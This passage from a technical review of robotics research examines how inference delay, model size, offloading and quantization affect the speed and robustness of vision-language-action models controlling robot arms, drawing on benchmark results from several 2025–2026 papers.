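*Towards Latency-aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from six cameras. One existing detector scored 39.1 on a desktop graphics card, where it processed 26 frames a second, and 29.9 on a Jetson AGX Orin, an onboard computer where it processed about two. The researchers retrained the detector for each frame rate, so this comparison changes slightly more than the delay. They also point out that a result can be out of date by up to twice the model's running time, because it is used until the next one replaces it.

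Peng and colleagues then tested faster software and prediction separately on the Jetson. Their own detector scored 30.4 when it kept each output until the next one was ready. Optimised software raised the speed to 3.4 frames a second and the score to 33.4. Predicting each object's path, without that software, gave a score of 35.3.

Both benchmarks use recorded drives, so a late detection cannot make the car brake late. Measuring how delay affects actions requires a machine that moves in response to the delayed output.

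### Four tasks with moving targets

The benchmark by Wen and colleagues has four tasks, including the one with the bowl and sliding plate described earlier. In the other three, a simulated arm drops a packet of cream cheese into a moving basket, picks a bowl off a moving cabinet, or opens a drawer in a moving cabinet. The researchers tested three VLAs, π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, which had all learned the tasks from demonstrations with still objects. They added delays from 0 to 250 ms in steps of 50 ms and moved the targets at speeds from 1 mm to 20 cm per second.

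The experiment added 100 ms of delay under synchronous execution by holding the arm still for two 50 ms steps while the target kept moving. It also extended the time limit by the length of the pauses, so that a robot could not fail just because it had spent time waiting. Each success rate comes from 200 trials, so rates near 50% have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

A 100 ms delay cut π0.5's success at setting the bowl down on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s from 71.5% to 40.5%. The same delay cut its success at grasping a bowl moving at that speed only from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even a 200 ms delay changed success by only a few percentage points on any task.

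One cause is that the robot acts on outdated observations, which matters most in tasks that need precision. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, while the basket's 12.2 cm opening allows a much larger error.

The other cause is that the pauses slow the arm down. The three VLAs move the arm at nearly the same pace however fast the target moves, probably because their training demonstrations had no moving targets. At a delay of 200 ms, pausing after every five actions reduced π0.5's average speed of approach to the basket by 34%, so the arm fell behind. The pauses also made it harder for the gripper to stay with the moving drawer.

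Wen and colleagues separated the effect of pauses from that of stale observations with an asynchronous schedule they call "lazy". The robot starts the next model run just early enough for the new chunk to arrive as the old one ends. Its observations are as stale on average as under synchronous execution, but it never pauses. With the basket moving at 0.1 m/s and a delay of 200 ms, the lazy schedule raised π0.5's success at dropping the packet into the basket from 48.5% to 81.5%, and MolmoAct2's from 57.0% to 92.0%. GR00T's success rose only from 30.0% to 32.0%. GR00T also did badly when the basket was almost still, so pauses were not its main problem.

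### Delay as extra speed

Delay makes a moving target harder to deal with, much as extra speed would. Wen and colleagues turned this into a formula. To predict success at a target speed $v$ with some delay, they look up the success rate that the same model achieves without delay at the speed $\lambda v$, where

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{s - s_0}{s_0} + b\,\frac{I}{H}$$

Here $s$ is the average staleness in action steps, and $s_0$ is the staleness of a synchronous robot with an instant model. $I$ is the number of steps the robot spends waiting per chunk, and $H$ is the number of actions it executes per chunk. The researchers fitted the sensitivity to stale images, $a$, and the sensitivity to pauses, $b$, separately for each model and task.

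For π0.5 setting down the bowl, $a$ is 0.33 and $b$ is 0.32. A delay of 200 ms raises the average staleness from two steps to six, as calculated earlier, and makes the robot wait four steps for every five actions, so

$$\lambda = 1 + 0.33 \times \frac{6-2}{2} + 0.32 \times \frac{4}{5} \approx 1.9$$

A plate moving at 0.1 m/s is then about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.19 m/s would be if the model responded instantly. The same calculation for all four tasks shows how much of the loss disappears when the robot keeps moving.

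| Task (π0.5, 200 ms delay) | $a$ | $b$ | $\lambda$ if the robot waits | $\lambda$ if it keeps moving (lazy schedule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop packet into basket | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| Set bowl on plate | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Grasp moving bowl | 0.23 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Open moving drawer | −0.03 | 1.41 | 2.07 | 0.94 |

For the basket and the drawer, changing the schedule removes nearly all of the penalty, and a faster model would add little. For the plate and the moving bowl, most of the penalty remains, so the robot needs fresher images. It can get them by starting each model run as soon as the last one ends, which is called the "continuous" schedule. With a delay of 50 ms, the one-step staleness calculated earlier gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.84, so the plate is easier to hit than it would be for a synchronous robot with no delay. The measured results are consistent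 with this, as the continuous schedule raised success from 51.5% to 70.0% on a plate moving at 0.125 m/s.

Wen and colleagues fitted the formula to some delays and predicted success rates at others, with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. The formula fits GR00T poorly. Its fitted $a$ for GR00T on the plate task is −1.00, which would literally mean that older images help. GR00T often fails this task even when the plate is almost still, because the plate starts in an unfamiliar place, so treating delay as extra speed makes little sense here.

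The formula also does not account for two effects in π0.5. With the fastest targets, waiting sometimes worked better than moving. At a target speed of 0.2 m/s and a delay of 200 ms, the synchronous robot grasped the bowl in 32.0% of trials, compared with 24.0% under the lazy schedule and 27.5% under the continuous one. With a delay of 250 ms, both asynchronous schedules failed more often even when the target was almost still. Success at dropping the packet into the basket fell from 93.0% to 76.0%, while the synchronous robot still succeeded in 91.0% of trials. At that delay, the asynchronous robot skips the first five actions of each chunk.

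### The same model on four systems

To show what these results mean for a deployed robot, Wen and colleagues estimated the delay of π0.5 on four combinations of computer and network. They then found the best schedule for each combination on the bowl task, with the plate moving at 0.075 m/s.

| Where π0.5 runs | Delay | Limit on model runs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby server over Wi-Fi | 37.8 ms | 20 per second | 95.0% |
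| Onboard computer (Jetson AGX Thor) | 72.8 ms | None | 84.5% |
| Shared server over 5G | 42.9 ms | 5 per second | 82.0% |
| Distant cloud server over a slow link | 217.9 ms | None | 41.5% |

Every row uses the same model, so the range from 95.0% to 41.5% comes entirely from delay and how often the robot can run the model. The distant server has a datacentre chip, an NVIDIA H100, but the slow link adds about 200 ms and cancels the benefit. The shared server has a shorter delay than the onboard computer but does slightly worse, because it can serve each robot only five times a second.

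These success rates come from simulations that round each delay up to the next 50 ms, not from robots connected to the four systems. The figure for the onboard computer also depends on specialised software. Without any speed-ups, Xu and colleagues measured 318 ms on that computer, which is longer than any delay in the benchmark.

### Checks in another simulator and on a real arm

Wen and colleagues repeated two tasks in a different simulator with DynamicVLA, a model trained on moving objects, because models trained only on still objects might be unusually sensitive to delay when a target moves. A delay of 240 ms still lowered the highest target speed at which the model succeeded at least half the time. That speed fell from 0.21 to 0.13 m/s for dropping a can into a moving box, and from 0.080 to 0.047 m/s for grasping a moving can.

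MolmoAct2 also controlled a small physical arm, with delays of 267, 367 and 467 ms. The arm succeeded in all five trials of every test with still objects. When a small bag moved at 2 cm per second, raising the delay from 267 to 467 ms reduced successful grasps from three in five to none. In another test, with a delay of 267 ms, the arm had to drop the bag into a bowl moving at 5 cm per second. It succeeded in two of five trials when it waited for the model, four under the lazy schedule and all five under the continuous one. Five trials per setting are too few for precise estimates, but the direction of the effects agrees with the simulations.

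The evidence that delay makes robots fail with moving targets is therefore strong, at least for robot arms handling objects on a table. It is much weaker evidence about injuries, because Wen and colleagues recorded task success, not collisions with people or the force of contact. A bowl that lands 4 cm from the centre of the plate counts as a failure, although nobody would be hurt, and a robot that completed its task after knocking into a person's arm would count as a success.

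### Hiding the delay without changing the model's size

Asynchronous execution removes the pauses, but the arm may jerk when it switches to a new chunk. Averaging the old and new chunks can be unsafe, because if one goes over an obstacle and the other goes under it, the average can steer the arm into the obstacle. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) tested a form of averaging on a two-armed robot with 100 and 200 ms of added delay. The arms shook enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

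Their alternative is real-time chunking, the Physical Intelligence method described earlier. For example, with a chunk of 16 actions and a delay of four steps, it fixes the first four actions of the new chunk. The next seven also overlap with the old chunk, and the method pulls them towards the old actions, less strongly with each step. It leaves the last five unconstrained.

Black and colleagues tested this with π0.5 on six tasks, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. Their 480 trials took 28 hours of robot time. The synchronous robot completed steadily less work per minute as they added delay. With real-time chunking, the robot completed just as much work per minute even with 200 ms of added delay. It also made faster progress than the synchronous robot after the researchers subtracted the synchronous robot's pauses, which suggests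 that it made fewer mistakes. The advantage was large for lighting the candle, the only task that did not allow another attempt after a mistake.

In these six tasks, objects move only when the robot moves them. The result therefore shows that a robot can do delicate work despite a delay of more than 300 ms, but not that it could handle objects that move on their own, for example by setting a bowl on a sliding plate. Black and colleagues added the delay partly to imitate a larger model or a distant server. They kept the model the same size, so they showed that a robot can tolerate a larger model's delay but did not test whether a larger model would do the work better.

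Real-time chunking takes extra computation, which raised the model's running time from 76 to 97 ms in these tests. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) avoids this by simulating the delay during training. The model receives the first few actions of each chunk and learns to continue from them, so it needs no correction when it runs. A later variant, *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026), restores the gradual transition between fixed and free actions. In a small test on one physical arm, it produced the smoothest commands, but the version without the gradual transition completed more of a sorting task.

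*VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates where the robot will be when the model finishes computing. The actions the robot will carry out in that time are already set when the computation starts, so VLASH adds those movements to the robot's current position and gives the model this future position together with the current image. Existing VLAs make little use of the position they receive, so VLASH retrains them on examples in which the same image goes with different positions and different correct actions. The method does not predict where a ball, plate or person will be.

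In Kinetix, a two-dimensional simulator with tasks such as throwing, catching and balancing, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time with a delay of four steps, compared with 51.2% for simply switching to each new chunk. In table tennis with a human opponent, π0.5 with VLASH returned 11 of 20 serves, while the same model returned none under synchronous execution, simple switching or real-time chunking.

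Tang and colleagues also report that VLASH cuts the longest possible reaction time by a factor of up to 11.8, from 546 to 46 ms. The model took 23 ms to run in both cases. The synchronous robot was slow because it finished half a second of planned movement before looking again, so even an instant model would have left its longest reaction time at 500 ms. Much of the improvement therefore comes from looking more often, which builders could also achieve by making the robot execute fewer actions per chunk. Tang and colleagues argue that training smaller models to reduce latency may limit the range of tasks a robot can do, but they did not test this.

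*Leave No Observation Behind* (Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) introduces A2C2, a method that adds a small network to the VLA and leaves the VLA itself unchanged. At every control step, the small network takes the newest image and the action the VLA had planned for that moment, and outputs a correction. A2C2 is the only one of these methods that lets the robot respond to new images while it waits for the VLA.

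### Where each method fails

The original tests of these methods used different models and tasks, mostly with delays of up to four steps. Four steps is 80 ms for a robot that takes 50 actions a second, but a slow cloud connection can cause a delay of 13 steps. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) compares four of the methods under the same conditions and with longer delays.

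In Kinetix, A2C2 did best, still solving more than 90% of tasks with a delay of eight steps, while simple switching solved fewer than 40%. Simulating the delay in training was also reliable there, even for delays longer than those used in training. When chunks and delays were long, real-time chunking was barely better than simple switching.

The order changed on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with still objects. Agouzoul used SmolVLA, a model with about 600 million parameters, and delays of up to 20 steps.

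| Method | Extra computation when running | Success with no delay | Success with a 20-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple switching | None | about 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 16% more time per chunk | about 75% | about 20% |
| Delay simulated in training | None | 57–60% | 25–33% |
| VLASH, trained for long delays | None | 57–61% | 55–56% |
| A2C2 | 7 ms per action | about 70% | about 58% |

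VLASH's steady results are probably too favourable because, on LIBERO, the implementation used the robot's true future position, taken from recorded demonstrations, which a deployed robot would not have. In Kinetix, VLASH had to work out the position itself. Training it there for delays of up to 15 steps improved its results at long delays but made them almost ten percentage points worse at short ones, so builders need to know in advance how long the delay will be.

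A2C2 handled delay best overall, but real-time chunking was slightly better at delays of up to two steps, perhaps because A2C2's corrections add errors when the VLA's actions are already good. Running the small network 50 times per chunk also raised total computation by 75%.

The sharp drop in performance with simple switching on LIBERO seems to contradict the finding by Wen and colleagues that delay hardly matters when objects are still. One difference is that their synchronous robot doesn't move while the model runs, so its image of a still scene remains accurate. An asynchronous robot keeps moving, so its image soon shows the arm in the wrong place.

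Part of the collapse may also come from how the LIBERO test handled chunks generated from old images. Agouzoul had the robot execute each chunk from its first action, although the robot had moved since the image was taken. In *Same Path, Less Time*, Chen (2026) found that starting each chunk at its first action, instead of skipping the part already covered, reduced π0.5's success from 93.5% to 71.0% because the arm repeated movements and overshot.

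When the robot skipped the right number of actions, delay only slightly reduced π0.5's success rate on still objects. In Chen's simulations, the model succeeded in 96.3% of trials with no delay. With a delay of 150 ms, it succeeded in 95.8% when the robot waited and 95.0% when the robot kept moving. SmolVLA's success rate fell more, from 75.0% with no delay to 64.0% when the robot waited and 60.0% when it kept moving. SmolVLA's delay was longer, at 250 ms, because it took longer to run in these tests, although it is the smaller model.

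When targets moved at 0.06 m/s, π0.5 succeeded in 40.0% of trials if it waited and 48.3% if it kept moving. Chen did not run these trials without delay, so it is unclear how much of the drop from 95% came from delay and how much from the model having learned to handle only still objects. Asynchronous execution cannot teach the model to handle moving ones. Most of these methods keep the robot's own movements consistent, but none predicts where the target will go. That kind of prediction improved the driving detectors' scores the most.

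## Timing measurements: whether smaller models are faster

Shrinking a model helps meet a deadline only if the smaller model runs faster. Measurements show that it often doesn't, because the way a vision-language-action model (VLA) generates actions usually affects its speed more than its size does.

Xu and colleagues timed 18 VLAs, which range from 0.45 billion to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model the same two camera images, robot position and instruction from LIBERO, and ran it on its own released software. One model can generate actions in two ways, which makes 19 configurations. Besides the Jetson, they used a second onboard computer, the AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395. The two computers read from memory at about the same speed, but the Jetson's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic is 4.4 times as high.

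The slowest configuration took 82 times as long per call as the fastest on the Jetson and 157 times as long on the AMD computer, where times ranged from 114 ms to 17.9 s. Parameter count explained only 9% of the variance in latency on the Jetson and 15% on the AMD computer, with both quantities on logarithmic scales. SmolVLA, the smallest model, took 191 ms on the Jetson, while SimpleVLA-RL, with 7.5 billion parameters, took 129 ms. On the AMD computer SmolVLA was faster, at 140 ms compared with 446 ms for SimpleVLA-RL, so a ranking from one computer may not hold on another.

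### Where the time goes

Xu and colleagues divided each call into seven stages. First, the main processor prepares the images and text, and then the computer copies them to the graphics processor. The model encodes the images, and its language model processes them together with the instruction, a stage known as prefill. Next, the model generates the actions, and the main processor converts these into commands for the robot. The seventh stage is any remaining time, such as gaps between the other six.

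Action generation was the longest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations on the Jetson, where it took between 42% and 99% of the call. Its duration is roughly

$$T_{\text{action}} \approx N\,t$$

where $N$ is the number of passes through the network that have to happen one after another and $t$ is the time per pass. A larger network usually raises $t$, but $N$ varies much more between designs.

VLA-0 has 3.8 billion parameters and outputs movements as decimal numbers, one token at a time. The test input required 208 output tokens at about 30 ms each, or 6.2 s in total. π0.5 is slightly larger, but it refines all 50 actions of a chunk together in ten steps of about 15 ms, or 0.15 s in total. OpenVLA-OFT has 7.7 billion parameters and produces its eight actions in a single pass, so its whole call takes 0.25 s, most of it spent processing the images and instruction.

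The clearest comparison comes from MolmoAct2, the model with two ways of generating actions. With the same weights, it took 553 ms when it refined a whole chunk and 1,275 ms when it generated tokens. The number of tokens also depended on the scene. Across 24 images from one task, latency varied by 122% of its typical value for the token version and 5% for the chunk version. An engineer planning for the slowest response would therefore have to allow even more time for the token version than its typical latency suggests.

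Long chunks spread the time of a call over more actions. π0.5 takes more than four times as long per call as VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, but it produces 50 actions instead of eight and so needs less time per action (8.1 ms against 11.6 ms). LIBERO's simulated robot carries out one action every 50 ms. Ten of the 19 configurations generate actions at least that fast on the Jetson, and nine do on the AMD computer. However, a model that keeps up can still react slowly if the robot finishes each chunk before starting the next, because 50 actions last 2.5 s.

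### Memory-bound and compute-bound work

In each pass, the processor has to read the network's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the minimum time:

$$t_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{W}{B},\ \frac{F}{P}\right)$$

Here $W$ is the number of bytes to read, $B$ the bytes the memory can deliver per second, $F$ the number of arithmetic operations and $P$ the operations the processor can do per second. Work is memory-bound if reading takes longer than the arithmetic, and compute-bound if the arithmetic takes longer.

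Generating actions is usually limited by memory bandwidth. In the fastest version of π0.5 on the Jetson, one refinement step reads 322 MB of weights, which takes at least 1.18 ms at the Jetson's 273 GB per second. The arithmetic would take about 0.02 ms. The measured time was 1.92 ms, and a processor with ten times the arithmetic speed would hardly reduce it. Profiling in *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* is consistent with this. π0 used 20 to 40% of the graphics processor's computing units while generating actions, compared with more than 90% while its language model read the input.

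The language model reads hundreds of tokens at once and uses each weight for all of them, so it does far more arithmetic per byte read. On the AMD computer, this stage of π0.5 needs at least 49 ms for arithmetic and 15 ms for reading weights, which makes it compute-bound. It actually took 116 ms, because the software used less than half of the processor's peak speed.

When work is memory-bound, storing each weight in half as many bits can save as much time as removing half of the weights. It can also speed up the arithmetic. X-VLA, the fastest model on the Jetson, took 77 ms with 16-bit weights and 646 ms with 32-bit weights. The 32-bit time would have made it slower than 12 of the other 18 configurations. Its actions were almost identical with either. The speedup was much more than twofold because the Jetson does 16-bit arithmetic about 30 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic.

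Using fewer bits saves time only if the software can make good use of them, and quantized models often ran slower in the LoopQ study, covered in the next section. Xu and colleagues got their largest gains from software that combines many small operations and stores weights in 4 bits, but it existed for only two of the 18 models and only on the Jetson. With this software, the time per call for one of the two models, GR00T N1.7, fell from 119 to 46 ms. Preparing the images and text on the main processor then took 39% of the call, up from 12%. A third of that preparation time was spent waking idle processor threads, a delay that a smaller network would not change.

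### When size does matter

The link between size and latency is weak because the models compared differ in design and software. Within one design, a larger model is slower. Jiang and colleagues built a calculator called VLA-Perf, which applies the formula for $t_{\min}$ to every operation in a model and adds the time for sending data. They estimate that π0, at 2.7 billion parameters, could run 19 times a second on the Jetson, while a version with 9.1 billion could run 3.9 times a second. Once builders have chosen good software and an efficient way of generating actions, a tight deadline still limits the size of an onboard model.

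The need for fast responses also limits how much past information a model can use. π0 acts only on its current images, which takes an estimated 53 ms on the Jetson. Adding images from 100 earlier moments would raise this to 123 ms, and adding 1,000 would raise it to 768 ms. A builder with a strict deadline might therefore keep all of the model's parameters but leave out the memory it needs to track where the robot put something a minute ago.

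These estimates assume near-perfect software. On a desktop graphics card, a carefully tuned version of π0 reached 73% to 83% of the speed VLA-Perf predicted. Ordinary software falls much further short, and without speed-ups the similar π0.5 takes more than 300 ms on the Jetson.

### Moving the model off the robot

Builders can also keep a large model and run it on a more powerful remote computer. Jiang and colleagues estimated the latency of π0 over several connections, including the time to send images and return actions. The remote computer is faster only if this total is below the onboard Jetson's 53 ms.

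| Connection | Server with a desktop graphics card (RTX 4090) | Server with a datacentre chip (B100) |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi 7, server nearby | 36 ms | 8 ms |
| 5G, server nearby | 56 ms | 28 ms |
| 4G, server nearby | 101 ms | 73 ms |
| Wired, fast link to the cloud | not estimated | 23 ms |

A nearby server with a datacentre chip is faster than the onboard computer on every connection except 4G. Splitting the model, with the language model on the server and the action expert on the robot, adds delay because the server has to send the robot a large set of intermediate results. Over Wi-Fi 7, that transfer takes 44 ms, and the total time rises to 75 ms.

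*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) measured the latency of four VLAs on a Jetson and on nearby servers connected over Wi-Fi 7. The servers cut latency by up to a factor of about three and were faster even for the small SmolVLA. The paper also cites earlier work showing that running the model onboard shortened a robot's operating time by up to about 45%.

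Microsoft researchers studied a robot that moves around and handles objects. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) found that smaller onboard graphics processors could not run all the necessary models, while larger ones drained the battery several hours faster. Microsoft's blog post, *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (2026), reports that moving models off the robot can improve task success and efficiency and make room for more advanced models. According to an AI-written news summary, Le Fil IA's *L'inférence déportée pour la robotique physique en conditions réelles* (2026), one test task was to find rubbish in a kitchen and put it in the bin. The summary also reports that mapping and planning slowed by up to 383% even on onboard processors with enough memory.

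The benefit of offloading depended on the network. Tens of milliseconds of extra latency made the robot less accurate at handling objects. Sending full-quality video to a distant cloud took an impractical amount of bandwidth, while compressing the video made the robot's maps less accurate. Offloading can therefore create a robustness problem, because a robot that works well near a strong Wi-Fi signal may fail in a corridor with a weak one. *VLA-ULAP* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a very small onboard model predicts most actions and the robot calls the full VLA over the network only occasionally.

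A robot's maker may also choose a small model to save battery power or memory, even if the robot has no tight deadline. Timing measurements therefore cannot show whether a delivery robot carries a small model for speed or for one of these other reasons.

### A very small model that does well

The strongest case for small models is TurboVLA (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which has 0.2 billion parameters and omits the large language model at the centre of most VLAs. A small text encoder processes the instruction, an image encoder processes the camera images, and a compact module combines their outputs. A decoder then produces 12 actions in one pass.

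TurboVLA succeeded in 97.6% of 2,000 trials on the standard LIBERO tasks and took 31.2 ms per call. π0.5, which has 17 times as many parameters, scored 96.9% and took 239 ms on the same graphics card. The difference in success is small enough to be chance, but TurboVLA's speed clearly did not lower its score. SmolVLA, another small model, took 213 ms and scored 87.3%, so TurboVLA's speed comes from its design as well as its size.

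The 31.2 ms was measured on a desktop RTX 4090, not an onboard computer, and excludes the time needed to prepare the images and copy them to the graphics processor. Better software cut it to 7.4 ms. That improvement would make little difference on LIBERO, because TurboVLA spends 600 ms carrying out its 12 actions before it processes new images.

Xie and colleagues did not test TurboVLA under visual conditions, such as lighting or camera positions, that were missing from its training. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated two-armed tasks, a 0.4-billion-parameter version succeeded in 88.0% of trials in plain scenes and 88.1% in randomised ones. But 25,000 of its 27,500 training demonstrations also came from randomised scenes, so this was not a visual distribution shift. The trials did test new wording, since the model had not seen the instructions before. On a physical arm, TurboVLA succeeded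 in 87.5% of 160 trials, about as often as π0.5, after both models had trained on demonstrations of the same four tasks.

Le Fil Robotique's *Plus rapide et meilleur ?* (2026) describes a review of seven simulated benchmarks, including RoboTwin. The review found that bugs and design limits in the benchmarks distort tests of sped-up VLAs.

LIBERO is a particularly weak test of what a robot loses when its builders remove the large language model, as TurboVLA's did. A model can score almost as well as TurboVLA on it without understanding any language. When Xie and colleagues trained a version that received no instructions, it still succeeded in 68.5% of trials, because the task is often clear from the scene. A version that received a code for each task instead of words reached 96.6%. Xie and colleagues write that TurboVLA is not designed for open-ended commands such as "clean the room", which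 require the robot to work out for itself what needs doing.

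## Experiments that shrink a robot's model and test it in unfamiliar conditions

Researchers test whether shrinking a model makes a robot less robust by running the original and compressed versions on the same tasks, first in familiar conditions and then in changed ones. Most use the simulated LIBERO tasks and a harder version called LIBERO-Plus.

### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO has 40 tasks for a robot arm at a table, in four groups of ten. The first group varies where the objects are, the second varies which object the robot must pick up, the third varies what the robot must do with the object, and the fourth has longer tasks with several stages. Robots normally train on demonstrations of the same tasks they are tested on, and many current VLAs succeed more than 93% of the time.

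*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks but changed seven conditions: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the amount of image noise and the layout of the objects. The benchmark contains 10,030 variants at five levels of difficulty.

Even full-size models did badly in unfamiliar conditions. π0 succeeded 94.2% of the time on the original tasks, but only 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. The success rate of UniVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 95.2% to 4.3% with a moved camera. New lighting and backgrounds usually reduced success rates less.

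The models also seem to have memorised where objects stand. Adding objects to the table hardly affected several of them, but moving the target object caused many failures. Rewording the instruction had a fairly small effect on OpenVLA-OFT, apparently because its actions depend little on the instruction. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and made similar swaps in other tasks, success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

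Newer models do better. In tests reported in *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026), π0.5 succeeded in 86.6% of perturbed tasks and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 in 78.2%.

These scores are weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in training and design. OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT both have about 7 billion parameters, but under changed lighting OpenVLA succeeded 4.4% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 85.8%. OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained variant of OpenVLA that also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. When the main camera moved, the version with the wrist camera scored 59.7% and a version without it scored 16.8%. π0.5 has less than half as many parameters as OpenVLA-OFT but is more robust.

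### Storing the model in fewer bits

Bukhari and colleagues compared quantized versions of four VLAs (π0.5, GR00T N1.5, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT) with the originals in more than 180,000 attempts at LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus tasks. For each comparison, they kept the trained model, the choice of layers to quantize and the software the same, and changed only the quantization method.

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, replaces each weight with the closest value that fits in the available bits. AWQ and GPTQ, two general methods from language-model research, use sample data to choose values that change the model's output less. The researchers also tested two methods designed for VLAs. ActQuant gives more bits to the parts of the model that most affect the robot's actions. QuantVLA uses 4-bit weights, stores intermediate results in 8 bits and corrects some of the resulting errors.

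The researchers tested the original and quantized versions on identical perturbed tasks to separate the failures that quantization added from those the original already had. They ran 2,016 or 5,014 tasks per version, enough to detect a loss of roughly 2 to 2.5 percentage points.

Simple 8-bit quantization caused no measurable loss in any of the four models. The table shows the results at 4 and 3 bits. Each model's first row gives the result for whichever of the three general 4-bit methods did worst under perturbation.

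| Model | Method | Change on LIBERO (points) | Change on LIBERO-Plus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 4 bits | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5 | Round-to-nearest, 3 bits | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, 4 bits | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.3 | −1.3 |
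| OpenVLA-OFT | ActQuant, 4 bits | −1.3 | −4.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | ActQuant, 3 bits | −1.7 | −8.4 |
| UniVLA | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |

General 4-bit methods caused little or no loss in performance on three of the four models. The exception was UniVLA, which generates discrete tokens, while the other three output continuous movements. The two specialised methods lost 2.3 to 4.9 points at 4 bits, but little of this loss appeared on standard LIBERO. Both also store intermediate results in fewer bits, but Bukhari and colleagues could not establish whether this was why they did worse. At 3 bits, plain rounding and ActQuant did about equally badly on π0.5, so the low number of bits is probably the main problem there.

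The losses grew with the difficulty of the task. Under the mildest perturbations, all tested versions of π0.5 and GR00T had success rates within about two percentage points of the originals. Under the most severe perturbations, GR00T succeeded 56.2% of the time and its QuantVLA version 43.8%.

Comparing a compressed model's actions with the original's on recorded images is an easier check, but it would not have predicted the losses under perturbation. AWQ changed π0.5's actions slightly more than 4-bit ActQuant did (3.6% versus 3.3%), yet AWQ lost almost nothing under perturbation, while ActQuant lost 2.3 points.

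Changing the software can affect a model's score as much as quantization does. The same unquantized π0.5 scored 86.6% on LIBERO-Plus with the researchers' own software and 82.9% with ActQuant's, although it scored about the same with both on LIBERO. ActQuant's software starts every action chunk from the same random numbers, so a robot that has failed once may repeat the failed movement. Bukhari and colleagues estimate that this could explain about half the gap.

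### Quantized models were rarely faster

Quantization reduced memory use by a factor of two to three, but on an NVIDIA H100 no quantized version of π0.5 or OpenVLA-OFT was faster than its 16-bit original. With standard software libraries, the quantized versions took 6% to 58% longer. On a Jetson AGX Thor, every 4-bit version was slower, in the worst case by 93%. The only speedups were on the L4, a smaller datacentre chip, where 4-bit versions that used 8-bit arithmetic were 4% to 14% faster.

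The methods shrink the wrong part of π0.5 to make it faster. They quantize the image encoder and the language model, which are mostly compute-bound, and leave the memory-bound action expert in 16 bits, although it takes 63% of the graphics processor's time. In one measurement, the quantized layers took only 11 ms of a 130.5 ms call. The processor also spends extra time on every call converting the compressed weights back into a usable form. Compiling the unquantized model, by contrast, made it 3.8 times as fast.

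The specialised runtime that Xu and colleagues used made π0.5 faster on the Thor with 4-bit weights, but a builder who quantizes a model without timing it could end up with a slower and less robust robot.

### Repairing a quantized model

In *Think Before You Distill*, Ruan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured larger losses in some cases and then tried to undo them. Their method, PIVOT-Q, lets the quantized model control the robot while the original model calculates the actions it would have taken. It selects the 20% of moments when the two models' actions differ most, immediately and over the next few steps, and trains the quantized model to imitate the original at those moments. It also trains the quantized model on some ordinary situations so that it can still handle them.

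| Model and quantization method | Change on LIBERO (points) | Original on LIBERO-Plus | Quantized | After PIVOT-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA | +0.6 | 75.7% | 66.4% | 75.7% |
| GR00T N1.5, HoloQ-VLA | −0.4 | 75.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% |
| π0.5, QuantVLA | −1.9 | 94.6% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| π0.5, HoloQ-VLA | +0.3 | 94.5% | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, QVLA | −12.2 | 74.2% | 63.6% | 69.2% |

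Quantization lowered success under perturbation by 1.8 to 10.6 points. PIVOT-Q recovered at least half of the loss in every case, and all of it for both versions of GR00T.

The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. GR00T's original score had a standard deviation of more than seven points across three runs, and Bukhari and colleagues measured a loss less than half as large from QuantVLA. The OpenVLA-OFT result is also unusual because the original model scored only 80.6% on standard LIBERO, far below the 97% that others report, and quantization lowered its score more there than under perturbation. Bukhari and colleagues found that QVLA's public code needed fixes before it would run on OpenVLA-OFT, so the implementation may partly explain the unusual result.

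The results probably overstate how much performance would recover in truly unfamiliar conditions. Ruan and colleagues used different random seeds for training and testing, but the same task configurations and starting positions. The repaired models, unlike the originals, had therefore been trained in the perturbed scenes used to test them.

The choice of which moments the quantized model learns from also matters less than the method's name suggests. On GR00T with QuantVLA, training on a random 20% of moments within each phase of the task gave 74.8%, close to the 75.7% for the moments the method selects. Training on every moment gave 74.1%.

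### Removing parameters

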